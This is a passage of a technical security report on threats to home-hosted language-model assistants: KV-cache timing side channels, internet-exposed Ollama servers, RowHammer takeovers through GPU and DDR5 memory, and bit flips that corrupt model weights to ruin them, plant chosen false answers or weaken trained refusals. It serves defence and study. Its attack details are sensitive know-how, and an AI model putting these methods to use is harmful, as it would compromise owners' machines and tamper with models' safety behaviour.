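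Other people's requests make it harder to tell cached replies from uncached ones by their timing. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this effect on a server that real people were using. The average gap between cached and uncached replies was 0.78 times the typical spread of the timings, and it fell to 0.21 after two simulated users started sending requests. A home server is idle for much of the day, which helps someone guessing from the timings.

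Even a busy server can leak information to a more elaborate attack. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) sent a guess surrounded by short requests and watched whether those requests finished early. On a server running vLLM, which is common in data centres, at up to half its capacity, a single guess revealed almost without error whether the cache held a given text of 256 tokens or more. Disguising the fast reply doesn't prevent this, because every request queued behind it also finishes sooner. Random delays work only if they are at least about ten times as long as the time saved, which would cancel much of the benefit of caching. Sun and Xiao list llama.cpp's server among programs that schedule work in the same general way, but the attacks they report are on vLLM and a similar server, SGLang.

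One recommended defense is a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. vLLM can provide this by mixing a different secret value into each group's cache keys. For a family using Ollama or llama.cpp, the simplest equivalent is a separate server for each person, though running two servers at once requires two copies of the weights in graphics memory.

### Servers open to the internet

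Ollama listens only on localhost by default, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000.

In the most recent count, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 running Ollama, according to Cornelißen. The model lists on 4,209 of these servers, or 54.8 per cent, showed signs of strangers. Some listed models that had come from bare internet addresses. On 55 servers, the lists contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file, though that does not prove that anyone read those files.

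*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, returned more than 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026. Cisco Talos had found 1,139 with the same query in September 2025, though better indexing by Shodan probably explains part of the rise. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 different hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36 per cent appeared only once and about 23,000 formed a persistent core. ThaiCERT's warning of May 2026 put the number above 300,000.

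These totals cannot show whether exposure is growing, because a one-day scan and a tally over most of a year measure different things. Home internet addresses also change, so a long tally can count one computer several times. Repeated scans by a single organisation are better evidence. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* that Censys had found an increase of more than 60 per cent in exposed AI tools of all kinds over nine months. In September, Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN's researchers had counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 per cent of them behind a web login.

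It is hard to tell how many of these machines are in people's homes. SentinelLABS places 56 per cent of its hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, but a second grouping of the same data puts only 32 per cent on telecom or residential networks.

Strangers find open servers quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that a security company put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and 426,832 requests followed in four weeks. Roughly three quarters were only for gathering information, such as listing models or checking versions, and about 6 per cent of the addresses sent requests for a model to write something. Sysdig, however, describes an intruder who used an open Ollama server to supply the model for a hacking tool, without exploiting any software flaw.

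Access to a model server gives a stranger less control than access to an agent. Over 48 per cent of the hosts in SentinelLABS's data advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS treats as the ability to execute code. But an Ollama server only writes the call, and a separate program has to carry it out, so the figure is weak evidence of how many machines would run a stranger's commands. llama.cpp's server is more dangerous if the owner has turned on its built-in tools, because then anyone who can reach it without a key can run commands on the machine.

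### What separation each change needs

A machine becomes multi-tenant when any of these parties shares it, regardless of how many accounts it has. The separation it then needs depends on what that party might try to do.

A separate account keeps files and processes apart unless the kernel is compromised. This is enough protection against people and agents who might pry but would not attack the kernel, provided each account has its own agent, saved logins and model server, and each server requires a key. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code that takes over that kernel must still escape the virtual machine to reach the owner's files. The owner should keep personal logins and shared folders out of the virtual machine.

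Programs in a virtual machine still use the same processor and memory chips as everything else on the computer. A new program or user that might try cache attacks or bit flips therefore needs a separate computer if the data is worth the effort of such an attack.

| Change to the one-user machine | Separation it needs |
|---|---|
| A relative starts using the assistant | A separate account with its own agent and model server |
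| The owner adds an agent with different permissions | A separate account, or a virtual machine if the agent reads strangers' text and can run commands |
| The owner installs a skill or plugin from an unknown author | A virtual machine |
| The agent runs code it has downloaded | A virtual machine that the owner discards after the task |
| The owner opens the model server to the home network | A login on the server, and a separate computer if untrusted people or devices use it |
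| The server accepts strangers, or people likely to attack one another | A separate computer for the service, and one for each hostile party if they can run code |

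## Can a program flip bits in memory and take over a home computer?

On some computers it can. In 2025, researchers showed that a program without special rights could take over a desktop PC in 109 seconds by flipping bits in its main memory. In 2026, other teams took over computers by flipping bits in the memory of a graphics card. All of these attacks used RowHammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in a nearby row.

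### How accessing one row changes another

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the amount of charge determines whether the bit is 0 or 1. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read from a row, the memory controller has to activate it, which copies the whole row into the bank's shared buffer. The controller must close that row before it can activate another in the same bank. If a program keeps switching between rows of the same bank, and its reads get past the processor's caches, each read causes a new activation.

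Every activation makes a little charge leak from the cells in neighbouring rows. Cells lose charge over time anyway, so the controller regularly refreshes each row by reading it and restoring the full charge. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives the usual refresh period as 32 to 64 milliseconds for main memory and 32 milliseconds or less for graphics memory. If a program activates the neighbouring rows often enough before the next refresh, a cell can lose so much charge that its bit reads wrongly. The refresh then writes the wrong value back to the cell.

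An attacker has ample time to flip bits between memory refreshes. Lin and colleagues measured a refresh period of 22 milliseconds on an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. One memory bank can carry out almost 500,000 row activations in that time. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same University of Toronto group, reports the first flips after 12,300 to 15,800 activations of a row in tests of four workstation cards.

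Bits in newer memory are generally easier to flip. Manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making the cells smaller and packing them closer together, so each cell holds less charge and its neighbours disturb it more. According to the *GPUHammer* paper, flipping a bit took 139,000 row activations in DDR3, 10,000 in the newer DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

### How attackers get past the defences

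Since DDR4, memory chips have included a defence called target row refresh. The chip tracks a few rows that programs are activating often and refreshes their neighbours early. Because it can track only a few, an attacker can activate decoy rows as well so that the chip misses the damaging ones. An attack called TRRespass did this in 2020. Two years later, Blacksmith activated the damaging rows much more often than the decoys and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4.

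Refreshing all of memory more often leaves less time for hammering, but it also slows the computer, because a bank cannot serve reads while it refreshes. The refresh rate would also have to rise as newer memory becomes easier to flip. LPDDR4 needs about one twenty-ninth as many activations as DDR3 did, but it isn't refreshed 29 times as often. Even the A6000's short refresh period didn't protect it. Controllers can also postpone refreshes, and a browser-based attack called Posthammer exploited those delays in 2025.

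An error-correcting code (ECC) repairs bit flips after they happen. The memory stores extra check bits with each block of data and uses them to find changed bits. The usual code corrects one flip per block and detects two.

The simplest code of this kind stores every bit four times, so the only valid codewords are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

- One flip produces 0100. This is one step from 0000 and three from 1111, so the memory restores 0000.
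- Two flips produce 0110, which is two steps from either codeword. The memory cannot tell which one it held, so it reports an uncorrectable error.
- Three flips produce 0111, which is one step from 1111. The memory "corrects" the last bit to get 1111 and records a routine repair.

If an attacker flips three bits, the code wrongly changes a fourth and completes the corruption. Real codes need far fewer check bits. Lin and colleagues inferred from their *GPUThor* experiments that Nvidia's cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. A code like that may still catch some triple flips, but they found one on the A6000 that it missed. The card flipped a fourth bit and reported a corrected error. Other researchers had already got past ECC in DDR3 and DDR4 main memory.

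ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the A6000's memory and can slow machine-learning models on it by up to 10 per cent, according to The Hacker News (2025). Owners of workstation cards can choose whether to turn ECC on, but many consumer cards do not offer it.

A more thorough defence would count every row's activations, so decoys could not hide the rows being hammered. The memory industry has standardised such counters, but *GPUHammer* reported in 2025 that no commercial system was known to use them.

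### How one flip opens up the rest of memory

Flipping a random bit usually achieves little. It may crash a program or change the colour of a pixel. Attackers who want to control the computer often target a page table instead.

Suppose an entry in a program's page table points to physical page 9, which is 1001 in binary. If the second bit from the left flips, the entry becomes 1101, or page 13. The hardware follows the altered entry like any other, so the program can now read and write page 13, although the kernel never gave it that page.

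If page 13 belongs to another program, the attacker gains access to one page of that program's data. If it contains another of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and fill in the number of any physical page. The attacker can then reach the kernel's memory, the agent's decrypted notes and the key to the memory store.

This takes preparation. The same bits tend to flip each time, so attackers can hammer memory they already own to find the weak ones. They then have to get the system to put a page table on a weak spot and another page table at the location the altered entry will point to. The flip must also change a useful part of the entry. In one of the graphics-card attacks, only 25 of an entry's 64 bits were useful to flip.

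An attacker can also flip bits outside page tables. SecurityWeek reports that an attack called ZenHammer altered the password check in sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights.

### What researchers have achieved on graphics cards

A graphics card keeps its own page tables in its memory. Each entry also records whether the page is in graphics memory or main memory. A program that takes over these tables can read everything on the card, including another program's KV cache, and can make the card read and write main memory.

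The IOMMU is supposed to block that last step, but on many computers it is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes it as off by default in BIOS settings (the computer's firmware settings), and the *GPUThor* paper describes this as common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

GPUHammer, in 2025, was the first RowHammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an A6000 with error correction (ECC) off, and used such flips to make machine-learning models less accurate. The attack did not give them control of the computer. They had in mind cloud customers who share a card, because the attack required the victim's data to be in the same graphics memory as the attacker's.

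In April 2026, two other groups announced attacks that did take over the computer if the IOMMU was off. GDDRHammer produced 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000. Its co-author Andrew Kwong said that an attacker could read and write all of the main processor's memory, "resulting in complete compromise of the machine". GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, and its result is the most relevant to the example machine because the RTX 3060 is an ordinary gaming card.

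Turning the IOMMU on would have stopped both of these attacks from reaching the rest of main memory. It did not stop GPUBreach, which the Toronto group announced the same week. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary program obtained a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights, on a computer with an A6000, ECC off and the IOMMU on.

The researchers bypassed the IOMMU by corrupting memory that the card was allowed to write. The card and Nvidia's kernel driver exchange data through shared structures in main memory, and the driver used this data without checking it properly. The corrupted data made the driver write to the wrong places inside the kernel. The IOMMU correctly limited the card's own access to memory, but it could not block the driver's writes.

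GPUBreach also extracted data without involving main memory. After gaining control of the card's page tables, it took secret keys from a program using Nvidia's cryptography library and copied a language model's weights. A local assistant's conversation would be exposed in the same way while its KV cache is on the card.

### GPUThor and the failure of error correction

Until August 2026, owners could stop all these attacks by turning on ECC, because the attacks rarely, if ever, flipped two bits in the same block. GPUThor changed that by producing far more flips. Earlier attacks had used most of their activations on decoys. By the paper's figures, GPUHammer activated a damaging row roughly 17,000 times per refresh period, just above the minimum needed, while GPUThor did so up to 110,000 times.

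Lin and colleagues first ran GPUThor with ECC off on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, hammering four banks of each card for 24 hours per bank. The number of bit flips ranged from 72,768 per gigabyte on the A4000 to 377,552 on the A5000. On the A6000, GPUThor produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for the earlier GPUHammer.

With so many weak bits, the attacker no longer has to search for long. With the IOMMU on, the complete privilege-escalation attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on the four cards. With GPUHammer's method, the same attack took 6.9 minutes on the A5000, 21.9 hours on the A6000 and several hours on each of the other two.

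The researchers then turned ECC on, but only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not let them change the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the researchers' paper demonstrates it only for the A6000.

Hammering four banks of that card produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour. Each error stopped every program on the card and left it unusable until a reset. These errors are enough for an attacker who only wants to keep crashing the owner's assistant.

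The researchers also turned some of these errors into root access. After ECC detects a double flip, the card keeps following the corrupted page table for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops the programs on it. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to change the kernel's record of which user their program was running as. The card then crashed, but the program kept its root rights. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places suitable for this method, which works only with the IOMMU off.

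With the IOMMU on, they needed the triple flip that ECC had missed. The card treated it as a successful correction, so nothing crashed and they had time to attack the driver as GPUBreach does. They found only one such flip, but the four banks they tested are about 1 per cent of the A6000's memory, so there are probably others elsewhere on the card.

Both methods take much longer to prepare than the attack without ECC. Finding usable combinations of weak bits without triggering the errors too early took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. A malicious program could spread this work over evenings when the owner is away, although hammering would compete with the owner's use of the card.

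| Attack | Cards | Settings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | ECC off | Less accurate models, no control of the computer |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Access to all main memory |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Privilege escalation on the host |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Root, through flaws in Nvidia's driver |
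| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Privilege escalation in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A6000 | ECC on, IOMMU off | Root, through double flips |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A6000 | ECC on, IOMMU on | Root, through the one triple flip found |

### DDR5 main memory

A computer without a vulnerable graphics card still has main memory, which is DDR5 in most recent desktops. For a few years DDR5 looked much safer than DDR4. ZenHammer flipped bits on only one of the ten DDR5 devices tested, SecurityWeek reports.

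Phoenix, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in September 2025, worked on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all from SK Hynix, the largest DDR5 maker. Its fastest takeover took 109 seconds, on a PC with default settings. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, identifies the test machine as a Ryzen 7 7700X PC running Ubuntu, which could easily be a home computer. DDR5 chips have a form of built-in ECC, but Tom's Hardware reports in *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* that neither this nor ordinary ECC stops Phoenix.

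The researchers tested only SK Hynix memory and one generation of AMD processors. The official vulnerability record, Tenable's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), covers SK Hynix modules made from January 2021 to December 2024. The researchers had analysed only SK Hynix's built-in defence, because working out how each manufacturer's defence behaves takes a great deal of effort. They warned against assuming that other makers' DDR5 is protected, according to SecurityWeek.

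Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4 per cent. AMD instead released firmware updates for its Ryzen desktop processors in September 2025 that let motherboard makers turn on Mixed Refresh Mode, which changes how and when the controller refreshes memory. In October 2026, Antipov reported that newer firmware for boards with AMD's AM5 socket uses this mode by default. The change may be older than the reports, since Wccftech lists several earlier firmware versions that already have it.

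Nobody has published a measurement of how much Mixed Refresh Mode slows a computer, and Phoenix's 8.4 per cent does not apply because the mechanism is different. The new timings can also make memory unstable if the owner tuned it by hand or uses a manufacturer's faster-than-standard profile. Owners whose programs crash after an update have a strong reason to switch back to the old mode, which may fix the crashes but also removes the added protection. They may not know what the setting was for.

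AMD gave its general advice on RowHammer earlier, in its response to ZenHammer. It recommended using ECC memory, raising the refresh rate above the standard one, and turning off postponed refresh. It also told customers to ask their memory or system manufacturer whether a particular product is susceptible. Few home users are likely to get a useful answer.

### Are home users really at risk?

*GPUBreach* concludes that RowHammer attacks on graphics cards threaten "not just multi-tenant settings, but all GPU users". Its attack does not need a second user, because the program attacks the computer it is already running on. In 2025 there was good reason to think that home users were not the people most at risk, because GPUHammer's attacker wanted to damage someone else's data on a shared card, and most people do not share their graphics card with strangers.

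GPUBreach is right that having only one user is no longer a defence, but "all GPU users" goes further than the hardware evidence. The paper demonstrated the attack on one model of card. The same group's later and much stronger attack, GPUThor, produced no bit flips on the RTX 4090, the laptop RTX 3080, or any of the newer workstation and data-centre models the group tested.

Those negative results are encouraging but not conclusive. The tests covered one gigabyte of memory per card. The researchers suggest that these cards may be immune or may have built-in defences that call for a different attack. The A6000 also seemed fairly resistant in 2025, when the best attack flipped 16 bits per gigabyte.

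The *GPUThor* tests did not cover several kinds of card that people commonly own. The paper lists no card with GDDR7, the memory in Nvidia's RTX 50 series, although The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on it. The Hacker News (2025) describes the RTX 5090 as unaffected because its memory has built-in ECC, but the same kind of protection did not stop Phoenix on DDR5. The tests also left out the desktop RTX 30 cards that use GDDR6, including the RTX 3060 on which GeForge had found flips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* warns that other cards in that series could be vulnerable. All these attacks were on Nvidia hardware, so they don't show whether AMD's and Intel's graphics cards are vulnerable.

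Antipov reported in late October 2026 that there was no confirmed case of RowHammer being used in a real attack. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, because an attacker who gains control of the kernel can remove traces, and a card with ECC off does not count flipped bits. Still, most criminals who can run a program on a home computer have easier options. The program can often copy the owner's files straight away, and an ordinary kernel bug would give it the same control as RowHammer without days of preparation or the right brand of memory. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, a commentary for the security company Kaspersky, calls this sort of attack "largely theoretical".

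RowHammer is likely to become easier to use. GPUBreach's code is already public, and GPUThor's was planned for release on 15 November 2026. Owners of the affected cards can't remove the weakness with an update because it is in the memory chips. RowHammer also doesn't require the owner to install anything. In 2021, researchers hammered main memory from JavaScript, the language that web pages use.

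A RowHammer takeover of the example machine is possible but currently unlikely. The risk depends on the exact memory in the computer, which few owners know and a designer writing for thousands of different machines can't know.

### What Nvidia's advice still achieves

In a July 2025 notice, Nvidia told owners to turn on ECC. After GPUThor, it advised using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching the card's error counts and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers, warns its members that updating the graphics driver does not fully solve the problem.

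Using ECC and the IOMMU together is worthwhile even though GPUThor got past both. With only ECC on, an attacker can use double flips, and GPUThor found 26 suitable ones. With only the IOMMU on, GPUBreach works without having to defeat error correction. With both on, the attacker needs a triple flip in exactly the right place, and GPUThor found just one after days of hammering.

Error counts can reveal an attack in progress, because hammering causes many more corrected errors than normal use does. But *GPUThor* found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. Cards without ECC have no such counter.

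The owner of a consumer card without ECC can still turn on the IOMMU and keep untrusted programs off the card. All the graphics-card attacks described here start with a program running its own code on the card, so confining untrusted programs to a virtual machine without access to the card blocks these attacks. The virtual machine does not protect main memory, where the owner has to rely on the refresh settings and the memory maker's built-in defences.

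## What do flipped bits do to the model itself?

An attacker who can flip bits can target the model's weights instead of page tables. The weights take up several gigabytes of the same memory, and altering them can change what the assistant writes. Most flips have no noticeable effect, but a few can ruin the model or change particular answers, and researchers have worked out how to find them.

### Why one bit can matter among billions

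In 16-bit floating point (FP16), a number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The exponent bits hold a whole number *e*, and the fraction bits give a factor between 1 and 2. The size of the number is that factor times 2<sup>*e*−15</sup>. For 0.5, the factor is exactly 1 and *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of these five bits flips, *e* becomes 30 (11110) and 0.5 becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. A flip in the last fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

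Most weights are well below 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit usually makes the weight 65,536 times as large. Each number a layer outputs is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so one enormous term outweighs the others, and later layers take the result as input.

Quantisation limits this damage. In a simple 4-bit format, 32 weights form a block and share one FP16 scale. Each weight is a whole number of steps from −8 to 7, and the scale sets the size of a step. With a scale of 1/64, the weights lie between −0.125 and about 0.109. A flip in a weight's own four bits moves it by at most eight steps and keeps it within this range. But a flip in the scale's top exponent bit turns 1/64 into 1,024, making every nonzero weight in the block 65,536 times as large. Only one of the block's 144 bits does this much damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) treats these scales as a separate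 target and cites work in which existing protections proved insufficient.

Quantised models also keep other small parts at high precision. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, store normalisation weights in floating point. These weights rescale the numbers inside the model, so an error in one can spread widely. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) compared flips in high-precision and quantised parts of ResNet18, a quantised image classifier. One random flip in a high-precision part typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one in a quantised part typically did not lower it.

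The high-precision parts made up less than 0.04 per cent of the bits in the four language models the researchers tested, so a random flip is unlikely to hit them. Flipping up to 64 random bits across the whole model reduced it to guessing in at most one run in eight.

Flipping chosen bits can do far more damage than flipping random ones. In a robot experiment from *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an intact model put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 tries. It succeeded in 16 tries after software changes equivalent to 100 random flips, and in none after changes equivalent to 100 chosen flips.

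### Flips that ruin a model

In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues flipped single bits in the memory of an A6000 with ECC off, attacking five image classifiers with FP16 weights. When a flip hit the top exponent bit of a weight, average accuracy fell from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Flips in fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers did not have to choose a particular weight. They moved the model a random distance in memory before each try and reported the worst result of 50. On average, eight tries were enough to remove over 99 per cent of a model's original accuracy.

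Abumandour and colleagues have since ruined language models by flipping bits in real memory. Their attack, CoarseHammer, requires knowing the model's architecture but not its weights, because it can use a flip almost anywhere in the model's high-precision parts. On a server with DDR4 memory, they attacked four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters running in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Each attack took about half a minute and flipped roughly 125 to 130 bits. Accuracy on a four-option test fell from between 56 and 64 per cent to a median of 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

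In simulations where every selected bit flipped, the median successful run needed at most 24 flips, even on the most resistant language model. Storing the weights in fewer bits did not help. CoarseHammer succeeded in 96 per cent of simulated runs on Llama 3.2 3B in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular with home users.

A flip can also do great harm without creating a huge weight. Some inputs to a layer are very large, so even a change of a few steps in a weight that multiplies one of them has a strong effect. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for such weights using a public dataset and a public model of the same design as the victim. The attack is gray-box, meaning the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its exact weights. On 4-bit models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, between one and 24 flips reduced multiple-choice accuracy to about the level of guessing.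 One flip was enough for Llama 2 7B, whose score on a general-knowledge test fell from 39.5 to 23.5 per cent. The paper reports no flips in real memory.

For most home users, it makes little difference whether an attack requires the exact weights, because anyone can download the file they use. It matters more to an owner who has privately trained a model further.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that a single bit flip cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 73.5 per cent to zero, and that their program could produce a flip in real memory in 31.7 seconds. They searched GGUF files for the critical bits, which requires the full weights.

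The reported hammering rate is hard to reconcile with RowHammer. At 464 accesses a second, a row would be accessed only about 30 times in a 64-millisecond refresh period, and a flip takes thousands of activations. Perhaps each counted access was a burst of many. Other experiments make the damage from one flip plausible, but the claim to have produced that flip in real memory needs confirmation.

### Flips that change particular behaviour

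The attack in *SilentStriker* (2025) makes a model's answers wrong but keeps its language fluent. An owner would soon notice a model that writes nonsense, but could easily mistake fluent wrong answers for the model's ordinary errors.

An attacker may instead want one particular wrong answer. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made three language models of 8 to 14 billion parameters give chosen false answers to two questions. After four flips, an 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. It still scored 81 per cent on a test of school mathematics. The main experiments took 3 to 14 flips, out of an allowed 50. Less plausible answers were harder to produce. Making the model answer with two names unrelated to the questions took 32 flips and did more damage to its performance on other tasks.

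This attack requires the exact weights. Finding each flip took about seven minutes on data-centre graphics processors. The researchers also describe a RowHammer set-up on a desktop with older DDR3 memory, but give no separate success rate for it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how reliably an attacker could make the chosen flips, though they are good evidence of what those flips do. Guo and colleagues note from earlier work that flips can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

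An attacker can also target the model's ability to stop writing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few of many subnetworks (experts) to process each token. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that a small group of experts strongly influences when an answer ends. Using the exact weights, they simulated three flips per expert in the router to make it select these experts less often.

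Targeting 25 experts made GPT-OSS-20B's answers 2.8 to 6.6 times as long on average, depending on the task. Flips aimed at 40 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts lengthened its answers far more but also turned its text into gibberish. In a test with a coding agent, the researchers switched experts off directly instead of flipping bits, and all ten tasks ran until they reached their step limit. Limits on steps and answer length contain this kind of attack. On a home computer, it wastes time and electricity, while a cloud customer would also pay for the extra tokens.

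### What a checksum at loading misses

A hash shows only that the model file was correct at the time of the check. RowHammer can change the copy in memory afterwards, so the file on disk still passes while the assistant gives altered answers. A kernel bug that lets a program change cached files would also let it alter the model after the check.

Safety claims based on tests of the published weights have this weakness too. A test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests describes the running assistant only while the weights in memory match the ones tested. Three measures can help:

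| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checking hashes in memory | Any flip in the copy it reads | Wrong answers written before the next check | Time to read and hash the weights |
| ECC | One flip per block, which it corrects, and two, which stop the card | Some triple flips | On the A6000, 6.25 per cent of memory and up to 10 per cent of speed |
| Reloading | Nothing, but it removes flips if the source is clean | Flips in the source, and any made after loading | An interruption while the model loads |

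Checking a model's weights for tampering once before an answer of several hundred tokens should be practical. A model that isn't a mixture of experts reads nearly all its weights from memory to produce each token, so a full check reads about as much data as producing one more token, although hashing the weights adds some work. According to *SilentStriker*, the overhead of scanning billions of weights is prohibitive. That is a fair objection to scanning them for every token, but not to an occasional check.

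A check for flipped bits has to read the copy that the model is using. Hashing the file again normally reads the page cache, so it can reveal flips there but not in graphics memory.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes that the server recompute the hash of each part of a conversation's stored KV cache whenever it reuses that part. If the hash has changed, the server discards the data and recalculates it. The paper argues that a fast, non-cryptographic hash is enough because flips change only a few bits. The same method could work for weights, although a server would have to check them less often than it uses them.

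Checking only part of the model is faster but leaves the rest unprotected. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences against these attacks protect only the main weights and omit the small high-precision parts that CoarseHammer targets. On the example machine, those parts probably take up a few megabytes, so a program could check them very often. Attackers can also avoid the protected parts. When Guo and colleagues treated the final layer of 8-bit Qwen3-8B as protected, their attack still worked, but it needed 17 flips instead of three.

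Software can also provide error correction on cards without ECC. For an 8-bit model with 7 billion parameters, one parity byte for every eight bytes of weights would take up about 0.9 gigabytes, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. *SANAI* (2026) avoids the extra memory by storing the parity inside the weights themselves. In one simulation with an 8 per cent error rate, a protected Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 8.3, compared with about a million without protection. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

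Hardware ECC protects weights better than it protects page tables. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found about 189,000 flips in the GPUThor tests on four cards. Only 387 pairs and two triples were close enough together that ECC could not have corrected them. Since a pair stops the card, an attacker who wants to change an answer unnoticed would need a triple to fall on weights that matter.

Restarting the server may not remove a flipped bit. The server copies the weights to the graphics card again, but the kernel may supply them from the page cache. If the flip was in the cache, the server gets the same corrupted page, because the kernel has no record that anything changed. Rebooting the computer clears the cache.

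The weak memory cells remain after the model is reloaded. CoarseHammer can repeat its attack each time a model loads, and large allocations on Nvidia cards tend to get the same physical memory on every run.

### How likely is a targeted attack?

To change one particular answer, an attacker must flip the right bits in the right direction and disturb little else. As with page tables, the attacker has to find weak memory cells and get the system to store each chosen weight so that the intended bit sits in one of those cells.

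Abumandour and colleagues estimated an attacker's chances when one bit in 100 million of the memory can flip. An attacker who has profiled one gibibyte has about a 1 in 400 chance of finding a place where one specific bit of the model can be flipped. If any bit in the high-precision parts will do, the chance is about 95 per cent or higher for the six small models they analysed. Damaging a model is therefore much easier than controlling it, especially when control takes several exact flips.

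Some memory is far weaker than that. On the researchers' server, about 37 bits per million could flip, so a gibibyte would contain around ten suitable places for any given bit, about half of which would flip it in the required direction. GPUThor's results on the A6000 work out at about 13 flips per million bits. Such hardware has enough weak cells for a targeted attack, and the harder problem is getting the weights onto them.

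How hard that is depends on the software. GPUHammer relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, and the paper left the card's standard allocation method for later work. CoarseHammer had to follow the victim program closely as it loaded and supply weak pages at the right moments.

llama.cpp may make the attack easier for layers that run on the main processor, because it uses the shared page cache. Earlier attacks on other kinds of model steered cached pages of the model file onto weak memory, which required access to the file. A program running under the owner's account usually has that access. For layers on the graphics card, an attacker would need a different method. None of these experiments changed a chosen answer from a quantised language model in the memory of a consumer graphics card.

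Here too, most attackers have simpler options than flipping bits. A program running under the owner's account can often rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the model file, although a hash check would expose the replacement. An attacker who has taken over the page tables can write new weights directly, much as Lin and colleagues tampered with library code in GPUBreach.

Targeted flips are mainly useful to an attacker who wants to secretly influence the model's answers and cannot do so by taking over the machine. That makes them unlikely on a home computer. Sabotaging the model takes less precision, but it gives a criminal little to sell, and the owner can usually undo it by rebooting.

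## Can another program read what a local model writes?

In two studies, a program without special rights reconstructed much of what a local model wrote by timing its own memory accesses. One of the studies also recovered the prompts. These attacks use a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals one program's data to another. Here the signal comes from the processor's caches, which the two programs share. The attacker doesn't have to change any memory or open the conversation, and the page tables work correctly throughout.

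### Two ways of watching a cache

A processor's caches hold data in blocks of 64 bytes called cache lines. Each core has small first- and second-level caches of its own, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. A read is much faster when the data is already in a cache, so a program can time a read to learn whether the data was there.

Flush+Reload lets one program spy on another when the two share a page of memory. The spy removes one 64-byte line of that page from the caches, waits a moment, then times how long it takes to read the line again. A fast read means that the other program used the line in the meantime.

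Prime+Probe needs no shared page. A cache is divided into sets, and each memory address maps to only one of them. The first-level data caches in the computers that Weiss and colleagues used for their main tests have 64 sets, each with room for 8 or 12 lines. The spy fills a set with its own data, waits, and reads that data again. If a read is slow, another program has used an address that maps to the same set and pushed out some of the spy's data. Prime+Probe is much less precise than an attack that uses a shared page, because on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory more than 100 million addresses map to each set.

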